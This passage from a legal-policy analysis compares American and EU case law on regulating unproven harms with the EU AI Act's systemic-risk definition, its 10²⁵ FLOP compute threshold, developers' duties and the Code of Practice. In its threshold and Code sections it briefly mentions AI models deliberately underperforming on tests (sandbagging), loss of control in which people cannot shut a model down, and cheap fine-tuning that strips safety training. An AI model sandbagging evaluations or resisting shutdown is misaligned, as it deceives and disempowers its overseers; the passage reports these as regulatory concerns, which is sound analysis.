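The Act's rules for frontier models are closer to the precautionary principle, because they impose duties on a whole class of models before anyone has shown that a particular one is dangerous. The court accepted a similar approach to dual-use antibiotics in Alpharma's case. Unlike pesticide makers, developers of these models do not need approval before release, but they must evaluate their models and assess and mitigate certain large-scale risks. In the terms of the Commission's 2000 guidelines, the Act assigns responsibility for producing evidence without fully reversing the burden of proof. A recital in the Code of Practice, which developers can follow to comply with these duties, does refer to the precautionary principle.

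If a developer went to court over a Commission restriction on its model, the older cases suggest that the Commission would need scientific support for its concern but would not have to prove that the harm would occur. If it disagreed with the panel of independent experts that advises it under the Act, it would also have to give reasons comparable in quality to theirs. *BASF Agro* suggests that it should also have a record of what it expected to happen with and without the restriction.

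After *Fidenato*, it is risky to rely on the precautionary principle to fill gaps in a law's text. Article 93 of the AI Act allows the Commission to request mitigation measures when an evaluation of a model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. If the concern were weaker, the principle would probably not justify the request. The courts would also defer less to the Commission on fines for developers of general-purpose models, because the Act allows them to cancel, reduce or increase those fines.

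## American courts on unproven harm, from leaded petrol to benzene

American federal law has no general precautionary principle. When a federal agency wants to act on an unproven harm, judges look to the statute that gave it the power, and a few words in that statute can decide who loses if the science is unsettled. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) won a case about lead in petrol in 1976, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets workplace safety rules, lost one about benzene in 1980. The outcomes depended largely on Congress's use of the phrase "will endanger" in the EPA's statute and the word "safe" in OSHA's.

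### Lead in petrol

Refiners began adding lead to petrol in 1923 to make engines more efficient. By the 1970s about 90% of American petrol contained it, and cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air. The companies that made and used the additives accepted that lead is toxic in high concentrations but disputed whether the lead in car exhaust did any harm. This was hard to establish because people also absorb lead from food, and some children swallow flakes of old lead paint.

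Section 211 of the Clean Air Act allowed EPA to restrict a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In November 1973 EPA concluded that lead from exhaust presented "a significant risk of harm" to people in cities, especially children. It ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol over five years to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon. Ethyl Corporation, which made lead additives, and several other companies challenged the rules in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to national regulations. A panel of three judges set the rules aside, but the full court reheard the case and upheld them by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976).

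The companies argued that EPA had to prove actual harm. Judge Skelly Wright, writing for the majority, answered that a hurricane can endanger a town even if the town escapes undamaged. He also compared section 211 with section 108 of the same Act, which let EPA set national air quality standards only for a pollutant that "has an adverse effect" on health. He reasoned that Congress had demanded proof of harm there because those standards forced every state to draw up a programme of controls. Congress had chosen a different phrase for fuel additives, so he concluded that it must have wanted EPA to act before the harm occurred.

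As a fallback, Ethyl argued that the harm had to be at least probable. Wright rejected this too. He reasoned that danger depends on both probability and severity, so a small chance of grave harm can count as much as a large chance of lesser harm. He relied on a 1975 case in which another appeals court required a mining company to stop dumping asbestos-like waste into Lake Superior, which supplied drinking water to nearby towns. That court called the theory that swallowing the waste caused cancer "acceptable but unproved".

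Wright gave several reasons why proof about lead might never arrive in time. People had been exposed at current levels for only 15 to 20 years, while the feared effects might take a lifetime. Everyone breathed lead, so researchers had no unexposed group for comparison, and they could not ethically test harmful doses on volunteers. He concluded that EPA did not need "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect" and could rely on trends, preliminary data and projections from imperfect data, but not on hunches or wild guesses.

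The companies also wanted EPA to show that exhaust lead was dangerous by itself. Wright replied that if air and food each contributed 30 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood, neither amount would be harmful alone, but the total of 60 would be a definite threat. An agency that had to judge each source separately could almost never act.

Judge Malcolm Wilkey, who wrote the main dissent, thought the argument over the legal standard was mostly semantic. He objected that the evidence was too thin and that EPA had hidden it from criticism. Every other government department that commented on EPA's first two scientific papers had rejected its conclusions. EPA then published a third paper on the same day as the final rules, relying on new studies that outsiders had been given almost no chance to examine. In one, researchers studying children in Newark found no significant link between blood lead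 and traffic in May 1973. By November they had added more children with low blood lead to the data and found a significant link. Judge George MacKinnon, who dissented separately, agreed that the Act was strongly precautionary but wanted EPA to show some danger with a demonstrable basis in fact. He would have sent the rules back to EPA for another round of comments.

Wilkey's complaint about procedure is the stronger part of his dissent. Later evidence favoured EPA on the substance. A national health survey found that average blood lead fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980, as refiners used less lead in petrol.

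### Benzene

Benzene is a solvent and a component of petrol. By the late 1970s studies had established that it causes leukaemia in workers who breathe a lot of it. The workplace limit had been 10 parts per million (ppm) of air since 1971, and in 1978 OSHA cut it to 1 ppm.

OSHA made this cut without estimating how many workers would fall ill at 10 ppm. Its policy for any carcinogen was to presume that no level is safe unless somebody proves otherwise, and then to set the lowest limit that industry could achieve. The direct evidence at low doses was weak. A Dow Chemical study found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, against an expected 0.2. The three had apparently never been exposed to more than 9 ppm, but they had probably worked with other suspect chemicals too. An industry witness calculated that the new limit would prevent at most two cancer deaths every six years among about 30,000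 workers. OSHA rejected that figure as hard to reconcile with the deaths on record, but said it could not produce its own from the available data. It estimated that the new limit would cost about 266 million dollars in equipment, plus operating costs of roughly 200 million in the first year and 34 million in each later year.

The U.S. Supreme Court struck down OSHA's new benzene limit in July 1980, in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*. Five of the nine justices voted against OSHA but disagreed on the reasons, so Justice John Paul Stevens's leading opinion spoke for a plurality rather than a majority. The statute required workplace standards to be "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". Stevens reasoned that "safe" does not mean free of all risk, since few people would call driving a car unsafe. OSHA therefore had to find that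 workers faced a significant risk at 10 ppm before it could lower the limit. OSHA had instead required industry to prove that a safe level existed.

Stevens used two examples to explain what he meant by a "significant" risk. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from drinking chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, he wrote, but a reasonable person might well see a significant risk in a one-in-a-thousand chance that regularly inhaling petrol vapour containing 2% benzene would be fatal. The two probabilities differ by a factor of a million, and Stevens left OSHA to decide where between them a risk becomes significant.

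The industry witness's own estimate falls much nearer the upper figure. Two deaths in six years among 30,000 workers is one death per 90,000 workers per year. Over a working life of 45 years the risk to each worker is

45 × 1/90,000 = 1/2,000.

This is half the risk that Stevens thought a reasonable person might act on. OSHA might have won if it had adopted its opponents' number and explained why it was significant. Stevens listed this as one possible reading of OSHA's decision, but found that OSHA had never made the argument.

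He also wrote that OSHA had to show it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure to 10 ppm presented a significant risk. Only two other justices joined that part. In the same part, however, he wrote that OSHA didn't need anything close to scientific certainty and could use cautious assumptions if a body of reputable scientific thought supported them. It could also require monitoring and medical tests below the limit, and tighten the limit later if the results showed it was too high.

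Justice Lewis Powell also voted against OSHA, and thought that the costs had to bear a reasonable relationship to the benefits. Justice William Rehnquist would have struck down part of the statute because he thought Congress had avoided the choice between lives and money and left it to an official. *The Significant Risk Test and OSHA's Attempts to Regulate Toxic Substances*, a law journal comment from 1981, calls the result "lengthy and confusing". A year after the benzene case, the U.S. Supreme Court settled the question of cost when it upheld OSHA's limits on cotton dust. Once OSHA has found a significant risk, it must do what is feasible and need not weigh costs against benefits.

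Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote the dissent in the benzene case for four justices. He pointed out that benzene leukaemia can take from two to more than 20 years to appear, and that few employers had measured exposure that long ago. Direct evidence about doses between 1 and 10 ppm would therefore not exist for the foreseeable future. He argued that the plurality's test penalised agencies for acting where data were missing, and placed the "burden of medical uncertainty" on workers, whom Congress had meant to protect. Congress had told OSHA to use the best available evidence because it expected the evidence to be incomplete.

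In 1987 OSHA adopted the 1 ppm limit again, with a numerical estimate that put the risk at 10 ppm well above one in a thousand. This showed that an agency could meet Stevens's test for benzene, as he had argued. It also bore out Marshall's warning about the test's consequences, because the weaker 10 ppm limit had stayed in force for nine more years.

### Predictions and refusals to act

The judges who upheld the lead rules disagreed about how closely courts should examine science. Chief Judge David Bazelon thought "technically illiterate judges" were dangerously unreliable at reviewing scientific evidence and wanted them to concentrate on an agency's procedures. Judge Harold Leventhal replied that judges must learn enough of the science to recognise an unreasonable decision.

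In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule that told licensing boards to assume permanently stored nuclear waste would release no radiation into the environment. Environmental groups had objected that nobody could know this. The Court held that judges must generally be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science. The Commission had disclosed the uncertainty and made pessimistic assumptions elsewhere in the same analysis. Deference helped a cautious agency in the leaded petrol case, but here it protected an optimistic assumption that made reactors easier to license.

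Courts do not always defer to an agency that refuses to decide. In 1977, the year after the lead decision, Congress amended the Clean Air Act's provision on vehicle emissions to cover pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health or welfare. In 2003 EPA declined to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, partly because it considered the science of climate change too uncertain. The Supreme Court ruled against it by five votes to four in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). The majority held that EPA could decline on that ground only if the uncertainty was so profound that it prevented a reasoned judgment on whether greenhouse gases contribute to climate change. The Court did not order EPA to regulate, but the agency had to answer the question posed by the statute. In 2009 EPA issued the endangerment finding, a formal determination that these gases threaten public health and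 welfare.

### Loper Bright and the endangerment finding

From 1984, the *Chevron* precedent required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion. They still defer to agencies on findings of fact and on policy choices within an agency's powers. A court today would give weight to EPA's view of how much lead reaches children's blood, but would decide independently what "will endanger" means. The lead decision might survive this change because Wright's majority concluded that EPA's reading was correct, even though it also spoke of deferring to that reading.

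EPA repealed the endangerment finding and all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles on 12 February 2026. According to Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding*, the agency argued mainly that the Clean Air Act gives it no authority to set vehicle standards to address global climate change. It relied partly on *Loper Bright*. Seventeen health and environmental groups sued in the D.C. Circuit within a week, and 24 states followed in March, along with cities and counties. Lawyers interviewed for *19 years ago, the Supreme Court told EPA it could regulate climate* (Nilsen, 2026) expected the case to take years and possibly reach the Supreme Court, where none of the five justices from the 2007 majority still sits.

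By mid-August the D.C. Circuit had still not set a timetable for the main arguments in the case, according to Watts Up With That?'s *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a blog post that supports the repeal. In July most of the challengers asked the court to pause the case. In their motion, which Menton (2026) quotes in order to attack it, they accuse EPA of replacing the analysis behind one of its arguments between the proposal and the final rule. Wilkey had made much the same complaint about the lead rules, when EPA was tightening regulation rather than loosening it.

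### The benzene test and the *Pfizer* test

The EU court in *Pfizer* and the benzene plurality both required real scientific support, but only the plurality required a finding that the risk was large enough to matter. OSHA would probably have won under *Pfizer*, since benzene was a known carcinogen and the government's research institute had recommended 1 ppm. The EU's Council would have had difficulty meeting the benzene test, because it had no figures on how much antibiotic resistance passed from animals to people.

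Suppose a regulator wants to restrict an AI model that might help a novice release a pathogen, although no model has yet caused an outbreak. Under *Pfizer*, the regulator could act if independent experts found credible evidence, from test results and uplift studies, that the model gave real help. The regulator would not have to say how likely an outbreak was.

Under the benzene test, the regulator would have to show that the risk was probably significant, not that an outbreak would probably happen. In the earlier example, experts placed the yearly probability of an accident between 0.01% and 1%. If the regulator counts anything above 0.2% as significant and treats every value in the range as equally likely, there is an 81% chance that the risk is significant, which meets the test. The chance falls to 35%, which fails the test, if the regulator treats every tenfold range as equally likely,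 so that 0.01% to 0.1% is as likely as 0.1% to 1%. The plurality allowed regulators to make cautious assumptions, which would help the regulator defend the first method, but only if reputable scientists supported that method.

Marshall's objection is stronger for AI than for benzene. OSHA could eventually extrapolate from workers who had died after high exposures, because scientists had a working theory of how risk falls with the dose. A regulator of frontier models would have to extrapolate from tests and weaker models, without a comparable theory relating a test score to a number of casualties. A legislature can spare the regulator this difficulty by putting the burden of proof on developers in the statute. Stevens noted that Congress had done so for some toxic substances, and he treated its failure to do so for workplaces as evidence that OSHA carried the burden.

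## The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk and its training-compute threshold

The AI Act places the burden of proof on developers of frontier models only on the question of whether a model poses "systemic risk". A developer that uses more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (a one followed by 25 zeros) to train a general-purpose model must take on extra duties unless it persuades the European Commission that the model poses no such risk. The Commission does not first have to show that the model could harm anyone. Whether this is sensible depends on what systemic risk means and how well a count of operations identifies the models that pose it.

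### The definition, phrase by phrase

The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) begins with a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". Taken strictly, this excludes any harm that weaker models can also cause. Small and old models can write false news stories and give biased answers, so neither problem seems specific to the frontier. Yet Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists harmful bias and disinformation as possible systemic risks, along with weapons development, attacks on computer systems and models that copy themselves. Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but cannot override its articles. The two texts are compatible if a very capable model makes an old harm much worse, for example by holding thousands of persuasive conversations at once, but the Act does not say this explicitly.

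Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". This standard is relative, so it rises whenever a more capable model appears. In July 2025, the European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, which explain how it will apply these rules but do not bind developers or courts. In them, the Commission confirms that it does not interpret "high-impact capabilities" as a fixed level of capability.

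The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. A model can therefore lose its high-impact capabilities, in the legal sense, without changing, because other models have improved. The most advanced model always meets the definition, even if it is harmless. A benzene limit written this way would apply only to the factories with the highest readings. If other factories became more polluted, a factory with 10 ppm in its air could fall outside the limit, although its workers would be no safer.

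A reasonable argument for a moving level is that people have had the least time to find out what the newest models can do, so surprises are most likely there. The argument is weaker for dangers that have already been identified, because a model that can help a novice make a pathogen can still do so after a better model comes out.

The word "recorded" ties the level to what testers have managed to measure, and their tests may not elicit everything a model can do. The Act also doesn't specify how many models count as the most advanced, or what happens when one model leads in programming and another in biology.

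The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market", wording that reflects the Act's legal basis in the internal market. The impact can come from the models' reach (how widely people and companies use them) or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act does not quantify "significant". An effect can be reasonably foreseeable without being likely, so the definition, like the *Pfizer* test, covers uncertainty but not ignorance.

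Finally, the effects must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which runs from a model's developer, through the companies that build products on the model, to the people who use those products. A security flaw in a popular model fits this condition easily, because every product built on the model may inherit it. An engineered pandemic fits less well, since a single user could start one and the disease would then spread from person to person rather than through products. Recital 110 still mentions weapons, so the drafters presumably thought that a dangerous capability can pass along the chain.

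The definition does not specify how the harm must come about, how probable it must be or how large. Misuse by criminals, an accident in a power grid and a model that escapes human control could all qualify. Article 3(2) includes probability in the definition of risk but sets no minimum. In the earlier numerical example, the risk would presumably be systemic at both ends of the experts' range, although the proposed rule was worth its cost at only one of them. A developer can therefore know that it must address a systemic risk without knowing how much effort the law requires. The American state laws on frontier models at least specify a number of casualties or an amount of damage. The EU's vaguer wording can cover a harm that legislators did not think to list in 2024, but it leaves most of the hard decisions to the Commission and developers.

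### How a model enters the class

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model counts as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Article 51 calls for "appropriate technical tools", such as benchmarks, to establish whether a model has high-impact capabilities, but the Commission's 2025 guidelines left these to be worked out later. In the meantime, under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, unless someone shows otherwise, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are additions, multiplications and similar steps on numbers in a computer's version of scientific notation.

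A developer that passes the threshold, or learns that it will, must notify the Commission within two weeks. The Commission expects developers to estimate their total training compute before the main training run starts, since they have to reserve computing capacity in advance. It reads the Act as requiring notification only on the basis of compute, either through the 10²⁵ threshold or through a similar one for companies that modify somebody else's model. On this reading, if a developer reached the frontier with less compute, its model would belong to the systemic-risk class, but the developer would have no duty to report this and the Commission would have to find out for itself.

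With its notification, the developer may argue under Article 52(2) that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. It must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results showing that the model is well behind the leading models. The Commission then considers whether this evidence manifestly calls the presumption into question, taking into account how far the model exceeds the threshold. The developer cannot rely on its safeguards at this stage, because in the Commission's view a model with safeguards still poses the risk that they are meant to reduce. Making the argument does not suspend the developer's duties. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end on the day it informs the developer. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

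This reverses the burden of proof less severely than OSHA tried to do for benzene, where industry may have had no way to meet the burden. An AI developer can succeed by proving that its model is behind the leaders, and public benchmarks will often make that easy. The developer of a leading model would have to show that its model's capabilities could not cause large-scale harm, which is harder because negative test results are weak evidence for that. The Commission gives no example of an argument of this kind that would succeed.

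The Commission can also designate a model, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists seven criteria for this decision:

- the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost and energy use
- the kinds of input and output, with biological sequences as an example
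- results on benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- a high impact on the internal market through reach, which the annex presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU can use the model
- the number of registered end-users

The annex does not weight the criteria, so the Commission has wide discretion. The criteria on reach are also hard to reconcile with the definition. They suggest that the Commission could designate a popular model of middling ability because its impact is equivalent to that of a frontier model. But under Article 3(65), systemic risk has to be specific to high-impact capabilities, which a middling model lacks. A developer could argue this in court, and the Commission would probably answer that Recital 111 treats significant reach as a separate ground for classification.

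### The four duties

Developers of all general-purpose models have duties concerning documentation and copyright, with some exemptions for open-source models. Article 55(1) adds four duties for developers of models with systemic risk. In the words of the Act, they must:

- "perform model evaluation" using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks"
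- "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources", whether these stem from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use
- "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures, to the Commission's AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities
- "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure

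Article 55's testing and reporting duties are procedural. Its duties to mitigate risks and protect the model are more substantive, but it sets no target for either and does not specify how much risk may remain after mitigation. The article also does not forbid the release of any model, although the Commission has separate powers to request restrictions. The Code of Practice largely lets developers set their own risk limits.

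The testing duty also refers to standardised protocols, but Europe has no official ones for these models yet. According to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the Commission had still not asked the European standards bodies to write any for general-purpose models. The Commission points developers to the Code of Practice instead, but only official standards would give them a legal presumption of compliance.

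### Counting the operations

For many large language models, the Commission gives this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

In the formula C ≈ 6PD, C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens, which are the words and fragments of words into which developers split text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The computer performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to process a token, then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes roughly twice as many operations.

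| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| 70 billion | 24 trillion | 1.01 × 10²⁵ | Yes, barely |

The largest of these is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* reports that the Austrian regulator RTR also puts the model's training compute at about 3.8 × 10²⁵. Of the two models with 70 billion parameters, one crosses the threshold only because its developer trained it on more text.

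Developers can instead multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. For example, an Nvidia H100 chip can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second, so a company running 16,000 of them at 40% of that speed would pass the threshold in about 18 days.

The training-compute count includes all compute that adds to the model's capabilities before deployment. If a developer generates 100 practice answers and trains the model on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Compute for safety tests and failed experiments does not count. In distillation, developers train a smaller model on a larger model's outputs, and the compute used to train the larger model does not count toward the smaller model's total.

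The Commission accepts estimates of training compute that are accurate to within 30%. This margin does not affect whether Llama 3.1 405B or the 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens crosses the threshold, but it can for models close to it. A developer could report 8 × 10²⁴ operations in good faith when the true figure was 1.04 × 10²⁵.

### Where compute and danger come apart

Recital 111 describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities", and the Commission calls it an imperfect proxy. Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing fast.

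One reason is that training has become more efficient. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The EU's institutions agreed on the threshold in December 2023, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models 32 months later, in August 2026. If the trend continued, the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 over that period, so a level of performance that took 10²⁵ operations in 2023 would have taken only about 6 × 10²³ by the end of it. This estimate is rough, because Ho and colleagues give a range of 5 to 14 months for the halving time, which puts the factor between about 5 and 84.

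Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. If the aim is to find models above a fixed level of danger, it should fall, because developers can now reach that level with much less compute. If the aim is to find the most advanced models, as Article 3(64) implies, it should rise as the leading developers use more compute. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to keep the threshold in line with "the state of the art", which favours raising it. Raising it would fit the Act's definition better, but models that can do everything that worried legislators in 2023 would then fall below the threshold.

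More compute doesn't always produce a better model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, concluded in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, released about five months earlier. OpenAI had put more effort into post-training, the stage in which developers train an existing model further on tasks such as mathematics and programming. Epoch AI regarded this as an exception and expected GPT-6 to use more compute again. Both models probably used more than 10²⁵ operations, so the EU's threshold would cover them. But if the Commission raised it to 10²⁶, the figure in some American state laws, it could cover GPT-4.5 and miss the more capable GPT-5.

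The training-compute count also excludes reasoning at run time, as Bengio and colleagues pointed out. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 70 billion parameters that writes a million tokens of reasoning uses about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations. Its developer can let it reason ten times as long, or run a thousand copies together, without adding to its training compute.

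Distillation leaves a larger gap. Suppose a company uses a trillion-parameter model to write a trillion tokens of training text, then trains a 30-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens, including that text. Writing the text takes about 2 × 10²⁴ operations and training the smaller model takes 3.6 × 10²⁴. The total of 5.6 × 10²⁴ is well below the threshold, although the smaller model may have acquired much of the larger one's skill. The Commission might treat the two as a single model if the same company made both, since it interprets "model" broadly, but that argument would not work if a different company trained the smaller one.

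Small specialised models can also be a concern. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, works with DNA sequences instead of human language. It has 40 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code, which took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. They left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants as a precaution against misuse, but another developer might include them. A model like this would be below the threshold. The Commission probably couldn't designate it either, because designation applies only to general-purpose models, even though the annex refers to biological sequences.

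The compute threshold for companies that modify an existing model has a similar problem. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be almost 1.3 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less compute. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that they could undo much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for under 20 cents. The original developer still has to consider the risk that someone will remove the safeguards, but whoever does so would have none of the duties in Article 55.

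Even a perfect measure of capability would not measure harm. According to Recital 111, systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities", but the recital gives no evidence for this. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that harm depends mostly on context. A model that writes a persuasive email usually has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so testing the model alone can't show how the email will be used.

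This criticism is right about many kinds of misuse. It seems weaker where the main obstacle is a lack of the capability itself, as it might be for someone who has a laboratory but not the expertise to use it. The AI Act's duties apply without anyone having to show that a particular model would remove that obstacle. An unproven link between capability and harm would be a poor basis for a ban, but it can justify requiring providers to look for dangers, which is most of what Article 55 demands.

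### The case for counting anyway

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend the use of compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They agree that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and should not determine what safety measures a developer has to take. They argue that it is still the best available first filter because it correlates with capability, developers can calculate it early, and outsiders can check it.

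Because the estimate comes before training, the Commission can hear about a model months before anyone can test it. Smaller organisations can also easily tell that the threshold does not apply to them, because reaching it takes more money than they could spend without noticing. The 16,000 chips in the example above would run for about seven million chip-hours before reaching 10²⁵ operations, which would cost about 14 million dollars at a rental price of two dollars per chip-hour.

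Compute is also fairly easy to verify, at least in principle, because an inspector could compare a developer's figure with its chip purchases, cloud bills and electricity use. In practice, the EU relies on what developers report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from November 2026 in which several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged the EU to build the capacity to check what developers report, such as their compute use.

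The alternatives to a compute threshold also have problems. Benchmark results come only after training, and a developer could try to avoid the Act's duties by putting little effort into getting high scores. A legal threshold based on scores might also encourage models to underperform deliberately, known as sandbagging, which researchers have already seen in experiments. The number of users is easy to count, but it is known only after release and is a poor measure of the risk from a rarely used model that can design weapons. By contrast, a developer can reduce its training compute only by accepting a weaker model or finding a more efficient method.

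A first filter like the compute threshold can tolerate mistakes if somebody corrects them later, but correction works better for models it wrongly includes than for those it wrongly leaves out. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold has the information and the motive to contest the presumption of systemic risk. But the Commission has to notice and designate a dangerous model below the threshold, usually without access to the developer's internal tests. This is a reason to set the threshold low and accept many rebuttals, although the Act reserves rebuttals for exceptional cases.

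### A threshold from 2023

Legislators chose a threshold that covered GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, the most advanced models at the end of 2023. They expected it to become outdated, so they gave the Commission the power to change it through delegated acts, which amend details of a law without a full legislative process. The European Parliament and the Council have three months to object to a delegated act and can extend that period by another three. The Commission must use this power "when necessary" to keep up with developments such as better algorithms and hardware, and it can also add benchmarks and other indicators.

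Luca Bertuzzi, a journalist at the regulatory news service MLex, reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold, together with a mechanism for rebuttal. The Commission planned to brief the member states in September 2025.

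In February 2026 the European Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarises an MLex report on an internal note. The note gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk. This order seems questionable, since changing the threshold would not address specialised models, distillation or reasoning at run time. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) noted that by April the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the following months. The EU amended other parts of the AI Act that summer, but the consolidated text of Article 51 from 27 July 2026 still has the original threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

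In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. They also considered a threshold that moves automatically, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast was that it would add only 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, a group closer to what most people would call the most advanced models. The Commission would not have to keep revising this threshold, but developers would need to know how much compute the largest training run had used, and the leading companies rarely publish that figure.

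## The EU Code of Practice, in which developers justify their own risk limits

Because Article 55 of the AI Act sets no limit on the risk that remains after mitigation, the Code of Practice has developers set their own limits, justify them, and hold a model back if it exceeds them. The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. Two of its chapters, on transparency and copyright, cover all general-purpose models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out ten commitments for models with systemic risk in a third chapter, on safety and security.

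### A voluntary code

Developers don't have to sign the Code. According to the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, the European Commission and the member states' AI Board have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act, and developers that sign can rely on it until European standards exist. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that those that don't sign must demonstrate compliance by other means.

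The Code states that following it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act, so a developer could in theory follow the whole chapter and still breach the Act. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, overstated the Code's legal effect when it wrote that the Code offers a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume that a developer who follows it complies with the Act. Article 55 reserves that presumption for official standards. Signing probably still helps developers. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

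In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are small and probably have no model above the compute threshold, so the safety chapter matters for far fewer than 21. Meta declined to sign, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), so it has to show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

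The Commission could not enforce the rules until August 2026. A few days before then, OpenAI described how its safety practices align with the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance (Future of Life Institute, 2025, *Overview of the Code of Practice*).

### From a list of risks to a scenario

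Under Measure 2.1, every signatory must assess four risks, which Appendix 1.4 lists:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents that a model makes easier or more harmful
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated attacks on computer systems
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

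This list removes some of the doubt left by the Act's definition of systemic risk. A signatory cannot skip cyber offence on the grounds that weaker models can also find software flaws. It must also look for other systemic risks, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights, and consider incidents and near misses involving similar models.

Appendix 1.4's description of cyber offence risk includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for attackers and significantly increasing the impact they can achieve. Both are comparisons with what attackers could do without the model, so the developer has to consider how much the model helps them as well as how skilled the model itself is. The appendix does not quantify "significantly".

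Measure 2.2 then requires scenarios that describe how the harm could happen. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that would fit. Moderately resourced criminals use a model to collect email addresses from small companies, write convincing messages and generate ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay. The developer decides how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them, as long as the result is "appropriate".

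### Testing the model

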